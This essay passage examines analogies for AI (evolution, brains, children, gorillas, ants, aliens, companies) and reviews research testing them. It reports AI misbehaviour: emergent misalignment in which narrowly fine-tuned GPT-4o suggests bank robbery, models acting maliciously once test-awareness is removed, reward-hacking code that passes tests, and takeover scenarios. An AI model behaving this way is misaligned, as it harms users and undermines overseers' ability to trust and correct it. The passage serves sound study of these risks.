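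Several of the advantages in the third step would disappear in such a system. People can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't recycle the connections involved. Byrnes suspects this is because temporal-difference learning is much cruder than gradient descent. Controlling what an AI reads would also matter less if it could think on its own, as a person can, and reach conclusions that nobody showed it.

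This puts two steps of the optimistic argument in tension, because the second is better evidence about AIs that learn as children do and the third is true of AIs that don't. Byrnes therefore asks Belrose and Pope to say openly that their essay won't apply if the most powerful AIs work differently from language models. If those AIs do work like language models, he finds many of the optimistic claims plausible, along with many of the pessimistic ones, and doesn't know which to believe.

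### What AI has borrowed from the brain

An analogy with a good record deserves more trust, and the brain's record is better than evolution's. In the online debate *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant could name several ideas that AI researchers had taken from the brain but none from evolution.

The clearest example of AI borrowing from the brain is the convolutional network, which dominated image recognition for years. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that each respond to edges in one small part of the visual field. Engineers later built networks whose first layers detect small patterns everywhere in a picture. Another example is experience replay. The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, replays recent events during rest, and in 2015 DeepMind's program for playing Atari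 games learned partly by replaying stored moments of play.

Temporal-difference learning is more relevant to values. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, drawing on research into animal conditioning. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that the dopamine cells of monkeys behave much as its equation predicts. The cells fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire at the light instead, and they fall quiet if the juice doesn't come. A method from AI helped to explain the brain, and experiments on monkeys could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

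Other features of the brain haven't carried over. A convolutional network uses the same connection strengths at every position in a picture, and nobody knows of a way for the cortex to do that. Gradient descent sends exact corrections backwards through the network, and the participants in the debate disagreed about whether brains do anything equivalent. A person can learn to ski without forgetting how to swim, but a network trained on one task and then another often loses the ability to do the first.

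A defender of the evolution analogy objected that this record is biased, because a brain-inspired network design can be published as a paper, while evolution may predict general facts without being credited for them. This is reasonable, but those predictions were mostly made after the facts were known. A more serious limitation is that the brain analogy's successes concern how to see, remember and learn from reward. None of them shows what a system will value once it has learned, so they give only modest support to claims about AI values.

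### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026 a team at Anthropic reported a similarity between language models and the human brain that nobody had designed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) draws on *global workspace theory*, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, specialised circuits do most of the brain's work without our awareness. A small selection of information enters a shared "workspace", where many circuits can use it, and we can then talk about it and reason with it.

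The team looked for information inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, and at each one its activity passes through a series of layers. The team measured how a tiny change in the activity *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* would alter the final layer's activity at the same position or a later one, *t*′:

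*J*(ℓ) = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) ]

E is an average over positions and a thousand different texts, which removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the activity's general tendency to make the model produce particular words. Applying *J* to the activity at any moment gives a list of words ranked by the strength of that tendency. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens and calls the part of the activity it picks out the J-space.

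They gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. When the team replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions.

Information outside the J-space had much less effect. For 90 questions, the team found the model's full internal pattern for the unspoken step and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when the team also held the relevant part of the J-space fixed.

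The model also has something like the division between deliberate and automatic thought. While it read a Spanish passage, the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French when asked to name it, and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the team suppressed much of the J-space, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its score on questions that need an unspoken step fell almost to zero.

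Some of this follows from the method, because the lens selects activity for its effect on words, so that activity should be expected to affect what the model says. The discovery is that it also plays a role in silent reasoning. The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. When the team exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, rising to 101 at double strength.

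Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped to develop the theory (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), calls the finding a landmark but lists many differences from the brain. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, while activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each token. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. When the team gave the model a blend of two country names, the middle layers similarly settled on one or the other, but it's unclear how close the resemblance is. About 25 word patterns can be active in the J-space at once, and they seem to make up around six coherent ideas, while people can usually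 hold three or four items in mind.

A harsher critic, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness and doubts that the paper will ever go through peer review. But Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and their claims about reasoning are falsifiable because any swap could have left the answer unchanged, as many did. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, which adds a little support, but most of the evidence still comes from one company's study of its own models.

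A workspace can serve any set of values, which matters more for a question about values. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, and found "secretly" and "trick" in its J-space. Dehaene and Naccache point out that Claude has no body to produce pleasure or pain and no lasting memory of its conversations. Children learn partly from pleasure, pain and lasting memories. The study therefore supports the view that people and models reason in similar ways, but it provides little evidence about whether they come to care about the same things.

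### When the likeness has a known cause

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution that brains and networks both arrive at because flexible reasoning requires it. Another possible explanation is that Claude learned from an enormous amount of text by people who have such a workspace and who constantly describe their thoughts and reason in writing.

Networks often recover whatever produced their data. Dehaene and Naccache mention a model that learned chess only from lists of moves, yet developed an internal map of the board and an estimate of a player's strength. A network trained on human writing may similarly recover features of human minds, including a workspace. To test this explanation against the possibility that a workspace is a universal solution, researchers could look for one in a network that had to solve problems requiring equal flexibility without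 any human text. Finding one would favour the universal solution.

Language models are a special case among AIs because they learn by predicting what humans write. Usually, a similarity between two systems is a clue that they may share something deeper. But given how language models are trained, we should already expect them to resemble humans in many ways, so each further example tells us less. That training is also a better reason to expect human-like concepts in a model than any resemblance between neurons and artificial units.

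There are also limits to what we can infer about a model's values from its training on human writing. Writing contains what people say about hunger and shame, but not the bodily processes that produce them. Its authors include swindlers and tyrants as well as saints, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue a swindler's letter. Learning from human writing therefore lets a model imitate almost any human character, good or bad. The more of its training consists of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, the less we can infer about its values from the writing it learned from.

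### The assistant as a character

After pretraining, developers train the model to respond as a particular character, a helpful assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after this stage. Both versions had a workspace, but only the later one's showed the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, while the model was still reading the user's message. The lens showed "fictional" when the model played another character, and "damn" when it failed to follow an instruction to suppress a thought.

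If the assistant is a character drawn from human writing, its traits should be linked as they are in people, so changing one should change others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began to give malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. In a more hopeful case, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever it was interrupted and asked to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. People who have to explain their principles aloud may also find them harder to ignore.

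The comparison fails when the character's account of itself doesn't match what the network does. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a model how it had added two numbers, and its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The network had actually used one pathway to estimate the rough total and another to work out the last digit.

Models are sometimes right about themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model about its own state. They concluded that models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. But another result suggests caution about what models say they feel. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions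 of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. We would expect this if Claude describes itself largely as it would describe a character in a story.

A character can also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In some safety evaluations, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's J-space, and removing them could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. Parents face a similar problem with children who behave well only while someone is watching.

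### Will carefully trained AIs come to care?

Many of these comparisons rest on the hope that AIs trained with care will come to care, as children do. This sounds more convincing than it is because "care" has three meanings here: the developers' thoroughness, a parent's love for a child, and the AI's concern for people. Without the shared word, the claim is that an AI thoroughly trained to behave considerately will act out of concern for people, even when it could harm them and get away with it.

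| What produces concern in children | Reason to think it critical | In a language model | In an AI built like a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn social drives | Some children show little concern for others despite a loving home | Missing, though human writing and developers' rewards might do the same job | Missing, unless engineers learn how to write them |
| Long contact with people who look after them | Severe isolation does lasting harm | Partly present, as text and ratings | Possible |
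| Living among equals who can see through them | Many people are selfish when they can get away with it | Present only while people can check its work | The same |

The first row is a critical disanalogy for an AI built like a brain. A careful upbringing works on drives that the AI would lack, and nobody yet knows how to supply them. The argument also fails as it stands for a language model, because it relies on the same drives. Its conclusion could still be true, since human writing may give a model a good understanding of what concern for others involves, and training may then make the model act on it. Children provide no evidence that this happens, because they don't learn kindness by predicting large amounts of text.

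Children are evidence for the weaker claim that a system learning from reward can come to care about other people, and not only about the reward. But like contraception in the evolution argument, this example proves only that an outcome is possible.

Researchers could test the stronger claim by pretraining one model on ordinary human writing and another on text with most examples of kindness removed, then giving both the same careful training. If only the first model stayed considerate when nobody seemed to be checking, the pretraining text would have mattered more than the later training that stands in for upbringing.

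## Gorillas, ants, aliens and companies: comparisons that mainly supply a picture

Evolution and upbringing are processes, so people can compare them with AI training step by step. Many popular comparisons instead describe a situation, such as a weak species living beside a strong one, for readers to imagine themselves in. A picture like this can support an argument, but usually a narrower one than it suggests, and readers tend to pick up other beliefs from it that nobody has argued for.

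### Humans and gorillas

Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line as well. Gorillas now survive largely because we let them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the risk that people who build machines more intelligent than themselves will end up in the gorillas' position. Campanella (2024) attributes human dominance to our much bigger brains, although we share almost 98% of our genes with gorillas.

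Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species. He argues that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence and will then have to keep power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

The comparison relies on a relation between intelligence and power. If that relation also holds for machines, we can't count on staying in control merely because we were here first. It doesn't follow that the machines would harm us. Gorillas suffer because humans want things, such as farmland, that conflict with what gorillas need. Russell therefore adds the premise that developers give machines fixed objectives but can't specify completely and correctly what people want. A highly competent machine with a slightly wrong objective could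 then cause a catastrophe without being conscious or malicious. Gorillas are no evidence for this premise, because they never gave humans an objective.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees are still vulnerable to us. Russell agrees that no single scale fits AI, since a search engine remembers well but can't plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore doesn't expect AI to overtake people at a single moment.

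A 2023 essay, *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, makes a version of the objection that still holds despite this answer. Many human abilities improved together as we evolved, which put us ahead of chimpanzees across the board, but an AI's abilities need not improve together. Even mathematicians can't rank one another on one scale, since each can prove theorems that others can't. The essay predicts a long period in which people and AIs are each better at different things. It also says that intelligence and agency evolved together in humans, but that an AI may have one without the other. It concedes that somebody will certainly build an AI that is like an individual creature with its own goals, but says that most powerful AIs probably won't be like that.

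The chimpanzee comparison shows that one species can dominate another without being better at everything. It doesn't show which abilities are enough for dominance, or whether an AI with those abilities could defeat people who had other AIs working for them. The gorilla comparison leaves out the possibility that people would have AIs working for them. It treats AIs as one species with its own goals, and people as animals that can do nothing about what happens to them.

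### Humans and ants

Comparing people to ants makes the gap much larger. The comparison is usually meant to illustrate indifference, since a builder who destroys an anthill has nothing against the ants, which are merely in the way. This supports the narrow claim that a powerful agent can do great harm without any hostility, and one example is enough to prove it. But the comparison also suggests that an AI would find us negligible and that nothing we did beforehand could affect how it treats us. It leaves out that people design and train AI systems and write the text they learn from, while ants had no such role in making humans.

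Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, reverses the comparison. He supposes that ants had somehow got humans to serve them, and asks which instructions would have turned out well for the ants. A superintelligent AI would probably have options that no human could think of, so we can't give examples of them. He uses ants because we can easily name options that would never occur to an ant. He presents seven arrangements as the memoirs of humans who lived under them.

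| What the ants get humans to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and spear anteaters | Humans never study disease, and colonies collapse when one strikes |
| Act freely, rewarded by the satisfaction of killing anteaters | Humans farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to kill them |
| Study in their spare time, but act as before | Humans identify a deadly fungus and do nothing new about it |
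| Inform the ants, but never intervene | Humans can report where food is, but can't explain infection |
| Take only actions that ants would recognise | Humans lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
| Do anything that leaves anthills and their surroundings unchanged | Humans colonise the galaxy to protect ants, who can never leave Earth |
| Do what ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council of humans argues about it and has some ants flown at close to the speed of light |

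Some of these match real proposals. The humans who may only inform the ants resemble "Scientist AI", a system that answers questions without acting in the world. The council resembles AIs that are uncertain what people want and try to learn it from people's behavior. Conitzer assumes that each method works as intended and asks whether we would like the result. He concludes that the more straightforward approaches, which researchers can test today, are relatively unlikely to work well for an AI that is to us as we are to ants.

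He acknowledges that the comparison fails in two ways, since ants could never have brought any of this about, and ants and humans both evolved, whereas AI is our own creation. He thinks neither difference matters because he is asking what such an arrangement would be like, not how it could arise. That seems right, but his argument also depends on the ants being unable to understand their options even when somebody explains them. People can learn from explanations, and a superintelligent AI might explain things very well.

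Conitzer doubts that this would be enough, noting that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it. But physicists can use the theory to make predictions and check them, and a patient can choose between two treatments without knowing the chemistry of either. We can often judge an option that we only partly understand, which an ant can't do. Our trouble with quantum theory is evidence that human understanding has limits, but not that we would be as helpless as ants.

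Conitzer describes several kinds of AI to which his argument wouldn't apply. An AI might be only slightly better than the best human experts. It might be dangerous because of one ability, such as quickly designing and releasing a deadly organism, or it might imitate people extremely well with little understanding. It might matter mainly because it could build a more powerful successor. Or it might surpass us intellectually but have no access to what it is like to be human. He thinks it is worth working on the safety of such systems, some of which may come first. His memoirs are a good way to explain what a very large gap in understanding would mean, but they give no reason to expect one.

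### Arriving aliens

Russell has also said that building superior AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. The narrow claim is that a mind can be very capable without sharing our motives or ways of thinking. This is based on the idea that a mind's motives depend on its history, so a mind with a very different history may want very different things.

Nobody has met an alien, however, so we would have to invent everything in the source column of Hesse's two columns. The comparison can therefore express an idea about minds without being evidence for it. Octopuses could provide better evidence for the same claim, because we know at least part of their history.

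Some people defend the comparison with aliens because it contains so little information. They argue that we can imagine friendly or indifferent aliens as easily as hostile ones, so the comparison is unlikely to make anyone overconfident. Someone who reasons from today's language models, by contrast, may too readily assume that future systems will keep their familiar habits. That warning is fair, but "alien" often suggests something much more specific, because many people think of films in which invaders arrive suddenly, with their technology complete and a single goal such as extermination.

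AI differs from alien invaders in several known ways. People develop it on Earth, in stages, and train it largely on human writing. They own the computers it runs on, and can read and change its connection strengths. People have an enormous number of ordinary conversations with it, whereas a first meeting with aliens would probably involve a few official representatives. The comparison with aliens leaves out these differences, although they don't make AI safe.

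A popular variant compares a language model to a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The mask stands for the model's later training. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* calls this a perfect metaphor because nobody knows what shoggoths are, so everyone can agree that AI is one.

### Companies and hired agents

Companies are a better source of analogies than aliens because they exist and economists have long studied them. Ajeya Cotra has pointed out that a company consists of people but often pursues something other than a simple average of what those people want. This supports the narrow claim that a system can have aims that none of its parts has, because its behaviour also depends on how the parts are organised and what the organisation rewards.

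Another comparison is with the *principal–agent problem*, which arises when one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act for her. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because there are too many possible circumstances, some can't be verified, and drafting takes time and money. As LaCroix and Bengio recount, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that AI developers can't write a complete reward function for much the same reasons.

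This comparison does well on Bartha's test. Contracts have gaps because people have limited foresight and writing everything down takes effort, and AI developers face both problems. Contracts still work tolerably well because courts and shared customs fill the gaps. AI systems don't automatically have this support, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that an AI will need a way to take account of what human communities consider wrong. The comparison misleads if we also assume that the AI, like most employees, wants its pay, fears prison and is about as capable as its employer.

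LaCroix and Bengio argue in the other direction, using trained networks to make the case for governing companies by broad principles instead of precise laws. They defend this argument explicitly, using the commonsense guidelines that Bartha collected. They say that the similarities are numerous, structural and relevant, and that the conclusion is modest because it doesn't specify what the principles should be.

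Part of the argument from companies is mathematical and doesn't depend on companies resembling AI overall. Suppose a factory that emits *e* tonnes of a pollutant makes a profit of 10*e* − *e*². Its profit peaks at 25, when it emits 5 tonnes. If the law allows only 3 tonnes, the factory will emit exactly 3 and earn 21. If the law allows 7, the factory will still emit 5. A company that maximises profit will therefore go right up to any limit that costs it money, and if lawmakers have set that limit slightly too high, the company will do harm while obeying the law.

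In this example the factory would also pay up to 4 to have the stricter law removed. LaCroix and Bengio treat lobbying as strong evidence that large corporations operate at such limits. They acknowledge that the solution to an optimisation problem does not always lie at a limit. When it does, the same mathematics applies to a company and to an AI, which is close to what Norton calls a fact of analogy.

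The mathematics explains why rules can fail, but not why principles would work better. To argue for principles, LaCroix and Bengio use a result about a common type of neural network. One could in theory write out its behaviour as simple rules, but the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of layers, so no short list could replace the network. They expect the same of decent conduct, which people can recognise but can't reduce to a few rules. They suggest giving civil servants more room for judgement and asking companies to maximise the common good, with auditors assessing the companies' effects on society as well as their finances.

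LaCroix and Bengio's real cases illustrate their proposal but don't test it. For example, accountants follow detailed rules in the United States and principles that require interpretation in Canada, but LaCroix and Bengio don't report which country's companies behave better. They call their argument strong, then say its conclusion is "at least plausible". The weaker description is more accurate. Comparing results in the two countries would provide better evidence than finding more similarities between companies and networks.

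In 2023, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi made a broader comparison, likening language models to markets, bureaucracies and democracies because all of them process huge amounts of information. Farrell concluded that language models are nothing new. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* calls the perspective interesting but argues that markets and bureaucracies turn information into prices and decisions for a whole society, whereas people use chatbots as tutors, researchers and programming assistants. All these systems do process information, but that similarity is too general to support Farrell's conclusion.

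### Are the pictures chosen to alarm?

In 2024, critics argued that people regularly mistake these comparisons for models of how AI works, even when the speaker meant them only as illustrations. Their examples included Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of an AI takeover to a nuclear war, which everyone loses, and Yudkowsky's description of a chatbot as a character played by an unseen actress. They also argued that speakers choose comparisons for the impression they make.

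One of their examples came from Cotra, who had repeated an art podcast's suggestion that training an AI may be like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which can be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. The critics asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever, since people select AIs for good behaviour as they have selected dogs. They also asked why someone worried about unintended goals should reason from human evolution and not from what a person learns in a lifetime. Cotra rejected the comparison of AI with Google Maps because engineers wrote Google Maps by hand, and the critics complained that the chimpanzee comparison was not held to the same standard.

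The critics accept that a chimpanzee can show what it would mean for a careful upbringing to fail, but deny that it shows how likely failure is. They say we could estimate that only by collecting all the relevant cases, including the reassuring ones, and seeing how often each outcome occurred. Otherwise, they say, we should rely on detailed arguments about AI itself.

One reply is that the original conversation was more balanced than this suggests, since Cotra and the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, also discussed the view of AI as a tool. The chimpanzee is a useful counterexample to the assumption that AIs will turn out well if we treat them as good parents treat children, but that doesn't make it a better guide than the dog to what will probably happen.

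One of the critics expects a future in which people shape AIs from the start to fill human roles. These AIs would share our concepts because they had learned from our data, and would become colleagues and friends to hundreds of millions of people. Opponents pointed out that this reads like a description of children growing up in a community. Friendship with hundreds of millions of people sounds reassuring to readers who already have children in mind, but it would sound alarming if the AIs were described as opaque machines that had learned from the internet how to manipulate us.

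The critic answered that he had labelled the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument. He was therefore not inconsistent, but his opponents' broader point still holds. Technical terms such as "reward" and "attention" can also imply comparisons. Someone who speaks of "social integration" may get the same effect as someone who says openly that AIs will be like children, but without showing opponents which assumption to attack or having to defend it.

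Not every argument about AI depends equally on analogy. One alignment researcher who often uses comparisons says he can make each point without the comparison, in something like simplified computer code. Restating an argument this way is a good test of whether it depends entirely on its comparison, which it does if no definite claim about AI is left. If a claim is left, people can examine it directly and treat the comparison as a convenience.

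Other defenders think a comparison only has to be accurate on the point the speaker is making, and that critics are wrong to ask which things AI resembles most. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody complains that the two are very different overall. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* similarly advises saying that a particular aspect of AI is like something else, rather than that AI as a whole is.

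In response, one critic said that he meets much more resistance when he compares AI to domesticated animals than to aliens, although domesticated animals at least exist. He admitted that this was only his recollection, but if it is accurate, people probably object more to the conclusion than to the quality of the comparison. The defenders' standard is still the right one, and people who apply it to comparisons with chimpanzees should also apply it to comparisons with dogs. Even when a comparison meets that standard, though, listeners may remember the picture and forget the qualifications.

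### What metaphors do to policy

Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI sorts 55 analogies for AI into five groups, by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how we relate to it, what people use it for or what side effects it has. The survey also lists the policy questions each analogy raises. These include deception and incomprehensibility when AI is called an alien, and incentives and incomplete contracts when it is called an agent. A lawmaker who thinks of AI as a product may turn to product-safety law, which doesn't cover risks that arise during development.

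According to Maas, metaphors can affect which inventions attract support, how scholars study a technology's effects, which problems get onto the political agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and courts respond. Some of the clearest cases come from courts, because judges often have to decide which older thing a new one resembles. In the United States, a company may have some protection from liability for what its chatbot says if a court treats the chatbot like a search engine, but not if the court treats it as the creator of its own content. Plaintiffs in a copyright case called image generators sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Their opponents compared the generators to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work of art, a comparison that would make training much easier to defend.

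Maas also describes how the American military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. He credits this with expanding the military's role in cybersecurity and supporting the creation of US Cyber Command. It is hard to know how much the word contributed, since the military might have wanted a larger role anyway. Organisations also choose metaphors that suit them. Social media firms, for example, resist being called "media companies", which could bring them under different rules.

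The Institute for Law & AI survey recommends asking which features of AI a metaphor highlights, which it hides, and what other metaphors would imply for regulation. It does not aim to find the correct metaphor.

An experiment can separate the effect of a metaphor from the interests of the people who use it. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, some participants read a description of crime as a beast and others read one of crime as a virus. Most people in both groups recommended law-and-order measures, but the majority was smaller in the virus group, which put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Metaphors may influence people more when the subject is AI, because fewer people have settled opinions about it than about crime. But the study wasn't about AI, so applying its result to words such as "alien" would itself be an argument from analogy.

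## Third step: testing an analogy on present-day AI models

The crime study measured how a metaphor affects its readers, which is a separate question from whether an analogy is right about AI. Researchers can partly answer the second question by working out what the analogy implies for an existing system, then training or observing that system.

In the evolution analogy, sweetness accompanied nutrition while selection shaped our ancestors, and people kept seeking sweetness after chemists separated the two. To test the analogy, an experimenter should reward a system for one thing in an environment where a second thing, the proxy, is always present too, and then separate them. If the same relation holds in AI training, the system will then skilfully pursue the proxy. A system that merely performs badly doesn't confirm the prediction, since people who use contraception haven't lost any abilities.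 If the system pursues what the training rewarded, the prediction has failed.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this test on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Afterwards, the researchers put the coin in random places.

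The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Sometimes they got the coin anyway because it lay in their path, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see coins would hit one by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. That would look like partial success without the baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

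Which proxy the agents had learned is less clear. Each agent had one part that chose moves and another that estimated how well things were going. The estimate was highest at the end wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to it. But when the researchers let agents pass through the wall, the agents did so all 114 times they reached it and kept moving right, even though the estimate was highest just before the wall. The two parts had learned different proxies for reaching the coin.

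Another of the team's games is closer to the human case. The agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues compare the keys with food and love in human evolution. In both cases the proxy occurs more often than what it leads to, which makes it easier to learn.

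These agents learned proxies even though gradient descent adjusted their connections directly. Proxies can therefore arise without the indirect route that Pope thought was critical in evolution, where selection acts on genes and genes only indirectly shape what a person learns to want. For these agents, it was enough that the reward depended on behaviour and that two goals led to the same behaviour in training, which supports a similar explanation of the human case over Pope's. But Langosco and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that their agents search internally for plans, as Hubinger's optimisers do.

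The failure was also easy to reduce. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins across the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco's agents kept heading for the corner where the cheese used to be until the researchers varied its position over quite a large area.

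*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. If the proxy and the true goal call for different actions in only one training level out of a thousand, an agent that pursues the proxy can still collect about 99.9% of the available reward. Training that maximises average reward then puts little pressure on the agent to change. The paper proposes minimising the largest *regret* instead, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a situation and the most it could have got there. A situation then counts fully however rarely it occurs. In experiments, this made agents more robust, though some still learned the proxy. The method can help only if training includes situations where the two goals call for different actions.

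### Predicting which proxy an agent will learn

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could have predicted sucralose from the conditions in which humans evolved. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make predictions of this kind for small agents. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and retrained many of them to find a second object. Then they tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

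The agents' choices in these unfamiliar mazes were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and assumed that

P(agent prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(B) − *s*(A)))

For the 108 agents that had trained without a second, unrewarded object in the maze, the researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the data. The scores then predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage of training, agents were still drawn to what they had learned to seek in the first. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, an agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

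Brown and Young also built a simple model, partly inspired by research on animal conditioning, that predicted these preferences from an agent's training history alone. The model had only a few adjustable parameters and worked for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. This counts against the idea that learned goals are unpredictable in principle. But mazes with a few colours and shapes allow far fewer proxies than the training of a language model. The persistence of early goals could help or harm developers, since it would protect the effects of both good and bad early training.

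### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Unlike maze agents, language models have learned from human writing, so their misbehaviour has another possible cause. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour after narrow training, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained each copy of GPT-4o on one type of answer in one subject, then tested it with 44 prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.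 Copies trained on correct answers didn't develop the problem, so narrow training alone wasn't the cause.

To find out what had changed, the team split the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active. They found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned copy they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Some models that reason in text also wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona.

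The team got the same effect from reinforcement learning. A score contains very little information about how to be a villain, so Wang and colleagues think the model already had something like a villain inside it. To look for its origin, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared persona features of this kind in open models with a million web documents like those used in pretraining. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. These stories are a plausible origin, but finding them doesn't show that the effect would disappear without them.

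The evolution analogy doesn't explain these results well. A proxy has to accompany the reward during training, but GPT-4o's narrow training on bad car advice never included robbing banks. The link more likely comes from human writing, where someone who knowingly gives dangerous advice is often wicked in other ways too. This supports the view that the assistant is a character whose traits change together. It also makes the misbehaviour rather conventional, unlike the alien drives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

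How often the effect appears depends on the training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answer rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% in three models with narrow training in medicine, finance and sports, respectively. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models trained on similar material showed a significant effect, at 18%, apparently because the researchers had mixed ordinary conversations into the training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied considerably between questions, and that a model's activity before the narrow training partly predicted where it would appear. Wang's team could also reverse the effect after insecure-code training, and 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it fully.

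### Learning to cheat

A model that cheats, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, does well on a faulty reward, whereas the agent in the coin experiment did badly on a correct one. Cheating therefore shows that developers rewarded something they didn't intend, but it isn't enough to show that the model has acquired a different goal from the one they rewarded.

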